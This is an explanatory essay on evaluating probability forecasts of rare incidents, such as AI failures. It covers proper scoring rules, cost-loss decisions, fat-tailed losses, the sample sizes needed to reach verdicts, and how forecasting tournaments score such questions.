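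Weights that depend only on what the evaluator knew beforehand are harmless. An evaluator can count a system that controls medical equipment ten times as much as a photo editor, provided that it counts ten times as much whether or not it fails. This multiplies the whole expected score for that system by ten and leaves the best forecast where it was. (The asymmetry setting in Parulekar and Liu's shifted-power loss is also safe, because it does not depend on the outcome.)

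CAWCR's guide to verification suggests that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences, as with fog at airports. That is a good argument for issuing more warnings, but forecasters can do so by warning at a lower probability, without changing the probability itself. In practice, it is easy to confuse lowering the warning threshold with raising the forecast probability. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology forecast summer thunderstorms over most of the tropics. Whenever the chance of rain exceeded 34%, forecasters raised the stated chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30%, which made a thunderstorm icon appear on public forecasts. A separate rule for the icon could have produced the same display without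 changing the probability.

### When a forecast is worth acting on

The cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century, puts the harm into the user's decision instead of the forecast. A user can pay a fixed cost for protection before each case. Without protection, the user suffers a fixed loss if the event happens. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the best policy by comparing the two expenses. Protection costs the same every time, while going without costs the probability of the event times the loss, on average. The user should therefore act when

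probability > cost ÷ loss.

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss and is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 10%. The loss here is the amount the precaution would prevent. If an inspection costs $15,000 and would prevent a $1 million incident, it is worth doing when the probability of the incident is above 1.5%. If it would prevent only half the damage, that threshold rises to 3%.

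The more damage an incident would do, the lower the probability needed to justify an inspection. If the damage would be ten times as great, the same inspection becomes worthwhile at a tenth of the probability, so the forecaster does not have to exaggerate the probability to account for severity.

The table applies the rule to the 1,000 cases, assuming that users take the forecasts at face value and that an inspection always prevents the incident. Expenses are in units of the loss from one incident, so inspecting nothing and suffering all 10 incidents has an expense of 10.

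| Cost ÷ loss | Using B | Using C | Using D | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 0.05 |
| 1.5% | 10.0 | 4.9 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 10.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

Only users whose ratio of inspection cost to incident cost lies between 0.43% and 10% gain from C. If an inspection costs $15,000 and an incident costs $1 million, a team using B would inspect nothing and lose $10 million. A team using C would inspect the 60 flagged systems for $0.9 million and lose $4 million to the four incidents elsewhere, for a total of $4.9 million.

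Everyone else would do as well with B as with C. Users with a ratio below 0.43% should inspect all 1,000 systems whether they consult B or C, because even C's lower forecast exceeds their threshold. Users with a ratio above 10% should inspect none, because even the flagged systems are not risky enough.

D's users do as well as C's when the ratio is between 2% and 10%, but D's exaggeration loses them money on either side of that range. At 1.5%, D's forecasts lead the team to inspect every system for $15 million, which is $5 million more than the incidents would have cost. Users with ratios between 10% and 50% lose money by inspecting 60 systems that were not worth inspecting.

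Richardson measures a forecast's value as the share of the possible saving that it delivers. C's value is 52% at a ratio of 1.5%. It peaks at 55% when the ratio equals the base rate, where it is the same as the Peirce score. The Brier skill score equals the overall value for users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. C's skill score is only 0.05 because nine-tenths of these imaginary users have a ratio above 10% and gain nothing. Richardson reports the same gap in a real forecasting system. More than 20 mm of rain fell in a day about 2% of the time, and forecasts of it had a Brier skill score of 0.06 but a value of about 0.6 for the users who gained most.

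Real users' ratios are rarely spread this evenly. In the studies Richardson cites, the ratio is 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. It may well be even lower for precautions against serious AI incidents.

Fixed costs and losses are a simplification. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds penalties for losses that build on one another and for the trust users lose after repeated false alarms. Its findings on forecast value depend heavily on its assumptions about compounding. Lost trust would count further against D, because its users would carry out hundreds of needless inspections.

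### Putting the weight on thresholds

The cost-loss table also leads to a proper score that emphasises severe incidents. Subtracting the expense of perfect foresight from a forecaster's expense leaves the penalties that Buja and colleagues add up over all thresholds. At a ratio of 5%, for example, C's excess expense is 7.0 − 0.5 = 6.5, which is 0.95 for each of 4 misses plus 0.05 for each of 54 false alarms. A Murphy diagram, described in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), plots the average excess per case against the threshold.

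Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that a forecaster whose curve is never above another's does at least as well under every proper score. C's curve is never above those of A, B or D, so no proper score could put any of them ahead of C. The curves for A and D cross several times, which is why changing the floor on the log score could reverse their order. D is better at thresholds below 1% and between 2% and 10%, while A is better between 1% and 2% and between 10% and 50%.

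When curves cross, the evaluator has to decide which thresholds matter. Loveday and colleagues, like Buja and colleagues, would match the weights to users' decisions. For severe incidents, that means putting more weight on low thresholds. The evaluator could, for example, keep the Brier score's constant weight below 10% and ignore every threshold above it. To calculate this score, the evaluator lowers all forecasts above 10% to 10%, calculates the squared errors as usual, and subtracts 0.81 for each incident.

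| Forecaster | All thresholds equal (Brier) | Thresholds below 10% only | Thresholds below 10% count ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 0% | 10.0 | 1.90 | 27.1 |
| B, always 1% | 9.9 | 1.80 | 26.1 |
| C, 10% or 0.43% | 9.4 | 1.28 | 20.9 |
| D, 50% or 2% | 19.2 | 1.52 | 32.9 |

These are totals for the 1,000 cases. With only the low thresholds, C's skill against B rises from 0.05 to 0.29, and D overtakes A and B because its warning sign helps users with low ratios. But the score then doesn't penalize a forecaster for saying 50%, or even 100%, when the risk is 10%. The last column avoids this by giving the higher thresholds some weight, and D comes last again. Unlike counting *incidents* ten times, counting low *thresholds* ten times does not put D first, because the threshold weights are the same whether or not an incident happens, and honest forecasts therefore still have the best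 expected score.

### Scoring several levels of severity

Forecasters can also give separate probabilities for different amounts of harm. An evaluator might ask whether an incident will cost more than $1 million, more than $10 million and more than $100 million, and give the questions weights of 1, 10 and 100. Each weight applies whether the answer turns out to be yes or no, so the weighting gives forecasters no reason to misstate their probabilities.

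A threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score evaluates the forecast probability of exceeding each possible level of harm, and the evaluator chooses how much weight each level gets. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, giving weight only to levels in the highest 5% restored the correct ranking. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

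Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally little better than ordinary ones at showing which of two forecasters was superior, and sometimes worse. In one test, they drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with frequent extremes, then compared a forecast that partly allowed for those extremes with one that assumed a normal distribution. As they moved the weight to higher values, the statistical tests increasingly favoured the normal distribution, which was the worse forecast. Few or no outcomes reached those values, and when none do, the forecaster who gave them the lowest probability scores best. A heavily weighted question about AI disasters would likewise favour forecaster A until a disaster happened, so an evaluator should publish the unweighted score as well.

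### Do good probabilities say anything about losses?

The cost-loss model assumes that everyone knows how large the loss will be. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, argues that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out the size of the loss. He is concerned with "fat-tailed" quantities, such as deaths in wars and pandemics, where a few enormous events can account for most of the total.

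Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, measures the error from estimating expected loss as the probability of crossing a threshold times the loss at that threshold. The error is small for a normal distribution. When outcomes exceed the threshold 1% of the time, for example, the true expected loss is 1.14 times the estimate. For a fat-tailed distribution, it is α/(α − 1) times the estimate, where α describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The "80/20" pattern, in which 20% of people own 80% of the land, has an α of about 1.16, so the true expected loss is more than seven times the estimate.

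Ignoring how far damage can exceed a threshold could reverse a safety team's decision. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance that a system will cause more than $1 million of damage, and an inspection costs $20,000. Multiplying 1% by $1 million gives an expected loss of $10,000, so the inspection looks too expensive. But if damage above $1 million follows a Pareto distribution in which the worst 20% of incidents cause 80% of the damage, the expected loss is about $72,500 and the team should inspect. The forecaster's Brier score would be the same in either case.

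Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, apply the argument to COVID-19. They estimate that α is below 1 for pandemic deaths, which implies an infinite average, so past averages carry very little information. They recommend studying the shape of the tail and taking early precautions against risks that can multiply through a whole society. They also call it a "masquerade" to assess such risks with forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for world events and receive Brier scores.

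The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the best-known tournaments, replied with two colleagues in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). They say that their programme was meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to short-term questions, and that they never claimed it measured extreme losses. Its questions were about events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They accept that extreme risks need other methods, including forecasts of the full range of outcomes and scores that punish missed rare events severely.

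One argument is that forecasters' accuracy is separate from how cautious a government wants to be. In one illustration, a typical forecaster who catches 84% of events raises false alarms in 67% of the cases where no event occurs, while a top forecaster catches as many events with false alarms in only 50%. A cautious government can insist on catching 99% of events, and at that level it will still have fewer false alarms with better forecasters than with worse ones. Deciding how many false alarms to tolerate is a value judgement for policymakers.

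Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution depends on unstated probabilities. If probabilities played no part, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb's side does exclude some threats by limiting the precautionary rule to systemic risks that multiply, but this gives no way to rank two such risks when there is money to address only one. In the cost-loss model, an infinite expected loss would justify any affordable precaution against either.

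Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) point out in their rejoinder, *The Probability Conflation*, that the probability of crossing a threshold can fall while the expected loss rises. For example, if new safeguards halve the chance of an AI incident from 1% to 0.5%, but the incidents that still happen cost $10 million instead of $1 million, the expected loss rises from $10,000 to $50,000. They also ask for proof that better probabilities help anyone, and doubt that refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

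In the cost-loss model, moving a forecast from 15% to 17% matters only for precautions that cost between 15% and 17% of the loss they avoid, which is probably very few. Tetlock and colleagues use a more favourable example, in which a president learns in autumn 2019 that the chance of a pandemic has risen from 1% to 10%. That rise would justify every precaution that costs between 1% and 10% of the loss avoided. Nobody knows whether tournament methods can improve forecasts of rare events this much. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their training probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested how rare events must be for this to happen.

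Taleb's side is right about the mathematics, and Tetlock and colleagues do not dispute it. But the formula in the rejoinder shows how probabilities can help. The expected loss from incidents above a threshold equals the threshold times the probability of crossing it, plus the area under a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each higher level. Questions about the probability of a loss exceeding $1 million, $10 million and $100 million provide points on that curve.

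Losses above the last question's threshold are difficult to estimate. In the 80/20 example, a third of the $72,500 comes from incidents that cost more than $1 billion, which would happen in about one case in 300,000. A forecaster could have an excellent record on all three questions and still be badly wrong about that third. Estimating it requires an assumption about the shape of the tail or a limit on how large the loss can be.

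## How many cases and incidents a verdict needs

Even where past data are plentiful, a forecaster can get an excellent score by luck. A proper scoring rule gives the better forecaster a better score on average, but an evaluator has only one record of outcomes, and when incidents are rare, a few of them determine the result.

Suppose forecaster X gives every case a 1% chance of an incident, Y gives 0.1%, and X is right. The chance that 100 independent cases pass without an incident is 36.6% (0.99¹⁰⁰) under X's forecast and 90.5% (0.999¹⁰⁰) under Y's. A record with no incidents therefore favours Y by about 2.5 to 1, even though Y is wrong by a factor of ten. More than a third of 100-case records will have no incidents. A single incident favours X by 10 to 1, because X gave it ten times the probability, but the 99 quiet cases in the same record reduce this to about 4 to 1.

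### From one case to two thousand

To find out how many cases would settle the matter, start with X's lead in a single case, which is Y's penalty minus X's.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| X's lead if an incident happens | 0.999² − 0.99² = 0.0179 | ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 |
| X's lead if nothing happens | 0.001² − 0.01² = −0.000099 | ln(0.99/0.999) = −0.00905 |
| Expected lead | 0.000081 | 0.01407 |
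| Standard deviation | 0.00179 | 0.230 |
| Cases until the expected lead is two standard errors | about 2,000 | about 1,100 |

The expected lead is 1% of the first row plus 99% of the second. Because the lead can take only two values, its standard deviation is the distance between them times √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. The standard error of the average lead over n independent cases is the standard deviation divided by √n. Setting the expected lead equal to two standard errors gives

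n = (2 × standard deviation ÷ expected lead)².

This comes to about 1,950 cases for the Brier score and 1,070 for the log score. About 20 incidents would happen in the 1,950 cases and 11 in the 1,070. The regulator with 120 cases a year would wait about 16 years for a verdict by the Brier score and 9 by the log score.

The usual bar for ruling out luck is a lead of two standard errors, but if the expected lead is only that large, about half of all records will fall short. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (a statistical power of 80%), the expected lead has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes roughly 3,800 cases with the Brier score and 2,100 with the log score.

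The log score needs fewer cases here only because X, the higher forecaster, is right. Both results depend on nothing except the number of incidents. X leads on the Brier score when incidents happen in more than 0.55% of cases, and on the log score when they happen in more than 0.39%. The lower bar helps X. If Y were right it would hurt Y, who by the same formula would need about 200 cases with the Brier score and 470 with the log score. (The formula is very rough at that point, since fewer than one incident would be expected.)

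### What a record without incidents supports

If the true incident rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 cases without an incident. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

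Such a record can count against high forecasts, but it cannot show that a forecast of one in a million was right, because the lowest forecast always fits best, however long the record. After 1,000 cases without an incident, the evidence favours one in a million over one in 1,000 by 2.7 to 1, but over one in 10,000 by only 1.1 to 1. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take 3 million cases without an incident, and that record would favour a forecast of one in a billion over one in a million by 20 to 1. Under the rule of three, it would take 600,000 messages without an instance of a behaviour to lower the upper limit on its rate to 1 in 200,000, which is OpenAI's detection limit.

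*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) includes similar calculations for tests that try to provoke harmful responses from AI models. The last column compares the harm rate in the first column with half that rate.

| Harm rate | Clean tests needed for a 5% chance of missing it | Clean tests needed to favour half the rate by 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
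| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the first row only. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 harmful requests. A run on it with no harmful responses favours a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by 1.3 to 1, while a run with one harmful response favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1. If both rates shrink and one stays double the other, a clean run comes closer to favouring neither rate, and the ratio from one harmful response approaches 2 to 1.

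Kaur stresses that clean runs are informative when harm is common. With 520 prompts, a run with no harmful responses favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1. A run with one harmful response still favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

A forecaster who defends one in a million after a short quiet record must therefore rely on other knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much this knowledge matters. In their example, doctors gave a new X-ray contrast agent to 167 patients, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so before seeing these results someone might reasonably have expected a similar risk from the new one and been 95% sure that it was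 below 0.75%. Combining these beliefs with the results from the 167 patients gives an estimate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%.

Even starting assumptions meant to express ignorance can affect the result. Winkler and colleagues found that different "noninformative" assumptions gave upper limits from nearly zero to 1.8%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that confidence in the failure rates people now want from self-driving cars would require very strong prior beliefs, justified by evidence from outside the road tests. An evaluator can examine the reasons for such beliefs, but a score on a record with no incidents doesn't test them.

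The upper limit is also a bad substitute for a forecast. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's limit as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, because this cautiously high rate made a false alarm seem more likely. The average estimate, which also drew on medical experts, was 5.3%.

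### Working out the chances beforehand

Before any outcomes arrive, an evaluator can calculate how often a planned comparison will reach the right verdict. Serafini and colleagues did this for 10,000 independent bins on an earthquake map. In their example, one forecaster gives each bin a probability of 0.1% and another gives a third of that. The researchers declare a winner only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the score difference lies on one side of zero.

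| True probability | Score | 0.1% wins | 0.033% wins | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| 0.1% | Log | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| 0.1% | Gambling, against a reference | almost never | 33% | 67% |
| 0.033% | Brier or log | almost never | 15% | 85% |
| 0.033% | Gambling, against a reference | almost never | 99% | 1% |

Even with 10,000 bins and a threefold difference between the forecasts, there is usually no verdict. If the 0.1% forecast is right, about ten bins will have an earthquake, but the Brier score gives a verdict for that forecast only if at least 13 do. However, the two proper scores rarely give a verdict for the wrong forecast.

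Seismologists had used the "parimutuel gambling score" to rank earthquake forecasts. Forecasters bet on each bin, and each one's score is the probability they gave the outcome, divided by the average probability all bettors gave it, minus 1. Here each forecaster bets separately against a reference forecast of 0.5%. The lower forecast scores 0.00033 more than the higher one in a quiet bin and 0.21 less in a bin with an earthquake. The higher forecast therefore gets the better total score only if more than 0.16% of bins have an earthquake, which is above the true rate of 0.1%. Because the reference is too high, betting further below it improves the score, and the wrong forecast wins a third of the time.

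Serafini and colleagues prove that the gambling score is proper only when exactly two forecasters bet against each other. With three or more, it rewards forecasters for disagreeing with the average of the rest.

### Comparing forecasters on the same cases

A Brier score can be reported with its standard error. *Appendix D Confidence Intervals*, part of the guide to the METplus weather-verification software, gives a formula from Bradley and colleagues. It amounts to averaging the fourth powers of the forecast errors, subtracting the square of the Brier score and dividing by the number of cases. The square root of the result is the standard error. In the 1,000-case example, B's score of 0.0099 has a standard error of 0.0031, six times C's lead over B. Siegert derived similar formulas for the terms of the split score, which have the small-sample bias described earlier.

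But C and B faced the same incidents, so they share most of that luck. An evaluator should subtract one forecaster's penalty from the other's in every case, then calculate the standard error of the differences. For C and B, that standard error is 0.00042, a tenth of what the evaluator would get by treating the two scores as unrelated.

C's lead over B is only 1.2 standard errors on the Brier score and 1.8 on the log score. If 10% and 0.43% are the true risks, C's expected lead would reach two standard errors after about 2,700 cases on the Brier score and 1,200 on the log score. In records of 1,000 cases, C would trail B on the Brier score about one time in eight, despite giving every system's exact risk. Bradley and colleagues found in simulations that it takes a few hundred cases to show skill at forecasting infrequent events. That would be too few for C, whose skill score is only 0.05.

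Confidence intervals based on standard errors rely on the average score difference being roughly normally distributed, which may not hold when a few incidents supply most of the total. Serafini and colleagues tested 95% intervals of this kind with an earthquake forecast for 8,993 squares of Italy. The intervals contained the true log score difference 88% to 96% of the time. Intervals for the Brier score difference were too narrow or too wide depending on the forecasts, and Serafini and colleagues advise against using intervals of this kind for that score.

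When two forecasters each give one probability for every case, as X and Y do, their score difference depends only on the incident rate, so an exact interval can be calculated. With 10 incidents in 1,000 cases, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. X wins on the log score because the whole interval is above 0.39%, the rate at which the two would tie. On the Brier score they would tie at 0.55%, which is inside the interval, so there is no verdict.

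When the forecasts vary, evaluators often use the bootstrap. They draw 1,000 cases at random from the record, allowing repeats, recalculate the score difference, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For C's lead over B, the interval runs from about −0.0002 to 0.0014. Bradley and colleagues give an approximate formula for error bars on Brier skill scores. In UCAR's *History for Brier Skill Score Error Bars*, a help-desk exchange about weather software, a staff member says its METviewer program uses the bootstrap for these scores, in the belief that no formula exists.

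The bootstrap can only resample incidents that happened. If the record contains one incident, 37% of the resamples contain none. If it contains no incidents, neither does any resample, and the interval for the incident rate shrinks to zero, whereas the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 3/n for n cases.

A permutation test for discrimination needs far fewer incidents. The evaluator keeps the forecasts fixed, shuffles the outcomes among the cases, and counts how often the shuffled outcomes fit the forecasts at least as well as the real ones. Only about one shuffle in 160,000 would put 6 or more of the 10 incidents among C's 60 flagged systems. If there were only two incidents, the probability that both would fall in flagged systems by chance is about one in 280. D passes as easily as C, and A and B can never pass. A safety team can therefore learn that a warning sign works long before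 anyone can show that its probabilities beat the base rate.

Tests for yes-or-no warnings need more care. Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, describe a paired test, similar to McNemar's, that counts only the cases in which one forecaster was right and the other wrong. If C warns about the flagged systems and A never warns, C alone is right in 6 cases and A alone in 54. The test then very strongly favors A, because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, as percentage correct does.

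Their skill test avoids this by checking whether incidents follow warnings more often than the user's ratio of cost to loss. When an inspection costs 1.5% of the loss from an incident, luck would produce a result as good as C's about 0.02% of the time. When it costs 5%, luck would do so about 6% of the time, so C's 60 warnings are not quite enough to convince that user.

### When incidents share a cause

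All these calculations assume independent cases. Suppose six products fail in the same month. If the failures were independent, they would favour X over Y by a million to 1. If all six products run on one AI model and a single flaw in it caused every failure, the evidence is closer to that from one incident, or 10 to 1.

Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which Kaur applies to AI tests:

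effective number of cases = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Suppose the 1,000 cases are 100 products over ten months, and the products run on five models, with 20 products each. If outcomes for products on the same model in the same month have a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7 and the 1,000 cases are worth about 150. X would need about 13,000 cases instead of 2,000. With a correlation of 1, only 50 cases would remain, one for each model in each month. Kaur treats the formula as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clusters when the correlation matters.

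The rule of three needs the same adjustment. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI, reports no false signals among 20 components, so the upper limit on the false-signal rate is 13.9%. Counting the same components separately under different conditions gives 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the protocol's safety claim is based on the 20. Kaur similarly counts an expert's hundred attempts to break a model as one trial if each attempt builds on the last.

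Clusters can also invalidate a permutation test. Suppose each of 17 models runs about 60 of the systems, C's flagged systems all run on one model, and a flaw in that model caused all six hits. Shuffling systems individually still gives a probability of one in 160,000. Shuffling whole models gives one in 17, the chance that a flag placed on a random model lands on the faulty one. The bootstrap should also draw whole models, or whole months if incidents cluster in time.

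According to Jarman and Smith, Wilks (2010) compared skill estimates for rain forecasts from independent events with those from a series in which each event depended on earlier ones. Wilks found that this dependence makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow, and that the problem grows as forecasts become more accurate and events rarer. The Brier skill score was less affected than the Brier score, and tests based on it were more likely to detect skill, especially in weak forecasts of rare events. Lahiri and Yang (2016), in *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation*, derived standard errors that allow for this dependence, and found that the usual ones understated the uncertainty in economic forecasts' scores.

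Successive outcomes can be correlated even when their scores are not, and the reverse can also happen. Jarman and Smith give an example of each. An evaluator should therefore check for correlation in the score differences themselves. The Diebold–Mariano test, which Serafini and colleagues suggest for clustered earthquakes, accounts for that correlation.

Cases collected before a software update may not count towards a verdict on the new version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use a self-driving car's safe record before an update as evidence about the car afterwards. Some of these methods assume that the update was an improvement. Without an assumption like this, n in the 3/n limit has to restart from zero with each new version.

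## How tournaments score questions that mostly resolve "no"

Forecasters in a tournament usually choose which questions to answer. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* points out that people can improve their average Brier score by picking easy ones. Questions about unlikely events are among the easiest because they will almost certainly resolve "no", meaning the organisers will declare that the event did not happen.

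A forecast's score can depend far more on the question than on the forecaster. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven AI models and attributes 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Tournaments therefore score each forecast against a reference, such as other people's forecasts, a coin flip or a market price.

### Standardised Brier scores

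For forecasts from Good Judgment Open, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* uses a standardised score:

standardised score = (forecaster's Brier score − average Brier score on the question) ÷ standard deviation of the Brier scores on the question.

A negative result is better than average. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) makes the same calculation for each day a question is open.

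Suppose the 1,000 cases are tournament questions and A, B, C and D are the only entrants. A, who always says 0%, comes first with an average score of −0.78, followed by C with −0.67, B with −0.20 and D with 1.65.

A wins because the scores on each question are divided by their standard deviation. On the 936 questions about unflagged systems that had no incident, the four Brier scores lie between 0 and 0.0004, with a standard deviation of 0.00016. Dividing by so small a number turns A's trivial lead over C into 0.11 points per question. When an unflagged system has an incident, the standard deviation is about 92 times larger, so A's mistake counts for little.

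The division therefore gives incidents less weight than cases without one. Weighting a proper score differently depending on the outcome makes it improper. For example, in a large crowd split evenly between forecasts of 1% and 2%, someone who believes the risk is 1% would get the best expected score by forecasting about 0.015%.

Subtracting without dividing avoids the problem. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the crowd's median forecast at that moment from the forecaster's own Brier score. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, as long as one person cannot move the median.

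### Metaculus: points against a coin flip or against other people

Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, partly because it wants to forecast "consequential tail events". In Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the Baseline score compares a forecast with a coin flip. For a yes-or-no question, the published values follow the formula

Baseline score = 100 × [1 + log₂(probability given to what happened)].

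A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty about the right answer would score 100. A forecast of 1% scores +99 if the event does not happen and −564 if it does.

A forecaster who always says 1% scores very well under this rule. In the 1,000-case example, B averages 92 points per question, while the median score on Metaculus was 17 as of November 2023. B gains these points because the rule uses 50% as its reference, which is a poor forecast for rare events, and no other forecaster loses points as a result.

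The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. With log scores written as penalties,

Peer score = 100 × (average log score of the other forecasters − forecaster's own log score).

The Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a forecaster gains points only when others lose them. If everyone says 1%, everyone scores zero. If everyone else says 5%, a forecaster who says 1% gains 4.1 points when nothing happens and loses 161 when the event occurs. On average, that forecaster gains 2.5 points per question if the true risk is 1% and loses 4.1 if it is 5%. In both cases, one event cancels the gains from 39 questions on which nothing happens.

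Metaculus also averages scores over the time a question is open. A question with a deadline, such as "Will this happen before 2030?", can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the deadline. If the average covered only the days before an early yes, forecasters could gain by starting with a high probability and lowering it later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the remaining days as zero.

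Metaculus creates another incentive by dividing prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total Peer score, if that total is positive. Unanswered questions add 0 to the total. Metaculus describes this method as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

A tournament on rare events may have too few questions for honest forecasters to win. Suppose there are 20 independent questions, each with a 1% risk, and everyone honestly forecasts 1% except one person, who forecasts 0.1% on every question. There is an 82% chance that no event happens, in which case this person finishes with 18 points and takes the whole prize, because everyone else's total is slightly negative. If an event happens, this person finishes more than 200 points down but doesn't have to pay anything.

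### ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters. Every two weeks, the institute poses 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and software generates the other half from sources such as economic data and Wikipedia.

Its main human comparison is with superforecasters, people whom earlier tournaments identified as highly accurate. They answered their questions in July 2024, before many of the AI models existed. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that ordinary Brier scores stopped working once entrants had answered different questions. They replaced them with a version adjusted for difficulty, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also sets out:

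adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

The difficulty of a market question on the main leaderboard is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of the generated questions by treating each score as the sum of a forecaster's ability and a question's difficulty.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result as a Brier Index:

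index = 100 × (1 − √average adjusted Brier score).

A forecaster with perfect foresight gets an unadjusted index of 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the index because few people can interpret squared probabilities. They also called it strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that for a single question it reduces to absolute error, which is improper. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake and explained in an addendum why it does not affect the ranking.

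The mistake matters more for a short list of rare events. For 20 independent questions with a 1% risk each, a forecaster who always says 0% has an expected unadjusted index of 95.8, while one who honestly says 1% has 95.0. Averaging over hundreds of mixed questions before taking the square root makes this distortion very small.

The table applies the scoring systems to the 1,000 cases. On Metaculus, A has to forecast 0.1%, the lowest value the site accepts. For ForecastBench, the market price is 1% for every system and the average difficulty is 0.077, the August 2026 figure.

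| Forecaster | Standardised Brier (lower is better) | Metaculus Baseline | Metaculus Peer | ForecastBench index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 0% | −0.78 | 89.9 | −1.1 | 72.2 |
| B, always 1% | −0.20 | 91.9 | 0.8 | 72.3 |
| C, 10% or 0.43% | −0.67 | 93.5 | 2.2 | 72.4 |
| D, 50% or 2% | 1.65 | 89.0 | −1.9 | 70.6 |

B has a positive Peer score because A and D make larger errors. On ForecastBench, B fairly earns nothing for repeating the market price, but C also earns little for the warning sign. Subtracting a question's difficulty removes the advantage of choosing an easy one, but it does not make the Brier score more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

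### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results.

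Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

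Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast did slightly better than the no-change algorithm, although the evidence is weak, and it showed no such advantage over the trend algorithm.

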